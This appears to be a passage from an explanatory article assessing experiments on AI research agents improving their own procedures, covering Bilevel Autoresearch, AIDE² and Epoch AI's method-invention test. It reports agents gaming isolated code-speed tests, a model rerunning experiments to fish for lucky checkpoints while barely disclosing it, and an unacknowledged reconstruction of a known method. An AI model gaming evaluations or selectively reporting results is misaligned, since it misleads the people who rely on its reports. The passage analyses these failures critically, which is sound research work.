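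People wrote that meta-skill, so the experiment can't show whether an outer loop would have found it. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) let a language model write the new procedure. Their inner loop is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which a model changes a setting in a small language model's training program, trains the small model for five minutes and keeps the change if its prediction error falls. The outer loop reads the inner loop's code and results and writes new Python code for choosing what to try next. The same DeepSeek model runs both loops.

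Each run had 30 attempts. The table gives the change in prediction error, so a larger negative number is better.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop only | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With adjusted search settings | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With adjusted settings and new search code | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |
| With new search code only | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |

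Qu and Lu describe the third row as a fivefold improvement over the first. All the large gains came from reducing the amount of text the small model reads before each weight update, which allowed many more updates in five minutes on their hardware. The inner loop on its own tried increasing this amount, which failed, and then kept returning to the same few ideas, with up to 22 rejected attempts in a row. The version with adjusted settings stopped changing the amount after the failed increase, so it never tried a decrease.

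In one of the two successful runs in the third row, the new code blocked recently tried values, and in the other it forced the search to vary different settings. Either could plausibly have led to the discovery. But two of the three runs in the last row made the same discovery, even though the new code was never successfully used there. The last row was meant to isolate the effect of the new code, but it instead shows that a run can find the winning change without it.

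Three runs per version are also too few. Even if every run of one version beat every run of the other, chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. Qu and Lu say reliable estimates would need at least ten runs. The extra computing time is a smaller concern, since the sessions that wrote new code added about six minutes to 150 minutes of training.

The missing experiment is to freeze the code that blocks recent values, restart the inner loop from the beginning, and compare it with the original loop over many runs and on other training problems. It would also need a check that the new code was running. In a preliminary trial, a bug made the program silently revert to the old code every time, so the results looked like those of a new procedure that didn't help.

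### A better research agent, and perhaps a better improver

AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, meets more of the conditions. Its inner agent is an improvement procedure, since it takes a working program and tries to improve it. The outer loop rewrites the inner agent's code. Every version of the inner agent gets the same starting programs, language model and dollar budget per task. Each version sees only a public score while it works, and the outer loop judges it by a score on hidden data.

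In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The 0.778 is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of a hundred noisy grades. One of the changes in the final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed, so a higher grade after that repair could partly reflect better scoring instead of better research.

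The tests on new tasks avoid both problems. Srikanth and colleagues compared agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in it. On all four, the final agent beat the starting one and did at least as well as the engineers' agent. However, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks.

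Much of the advantage may come from cheaper prompts. The starting agent's prompts contained the whole history of the search, while the final agent's contained a short summary and were between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed dollar budget allows more attempts. Comparing the agents at an equal number of attempts would have hidden this gain, even though it matters to anyone paying for the search.

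A third set of fresh tasks tested behaviour that the outer loop had never scored. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and Srikanth and colleagues then put the resulting code into real training programs to see whether the speed-up remained. Agents gamed the isolated test in 12 of 38 cases (32%), down from 21 (55%).

All this supports procedure improvement. To look for recursion, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test*. They put the agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, which had run the loop until then. Both arms started with the same inner agent and ran three times for 50 steps. The engineers' agent served as what Luo and colleagues call a *fixed-improver control*. If the mid-run agent did better, that would show that changing the improver helped, but not which acquired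 knowledge was responsible.

The final grades averaged 0.780 for the new improver and 0.782 for the old one. The new improver got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the old one after about 40, so the new one may learn faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to decide. If 50 steps take about half as long as the original 100, nine runs of each improver would need about 72 days of continuous computing, and a proper comparison would also test every resulting agent on outside benchmarks.

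### Inventing a method instead of revising instructions

Rewriting a research agent's instructions is far from doing all of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

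On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it trained much more slowly, and at equal training time the part that counted achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. An outer loop that tests many versions on the same tasks and reports the best can make the same mistake, even if nobody intends to mislead.

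SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with an unacknowledged partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, so prior exposure to the idea was not enough for them to implement it well.

HiSME's outer loop has a much easier task, since it only has to change a few sentences of advice. Epoch AI's test required a new way of changing a model's weights, plus the code and experiments to show that it worked. The test also measured how good each model was at research, not whether any model had improved, so the low scores are no evidence against the gains from revising written procedures.

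Models do far better when the target is precise and known techniques are enough. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.
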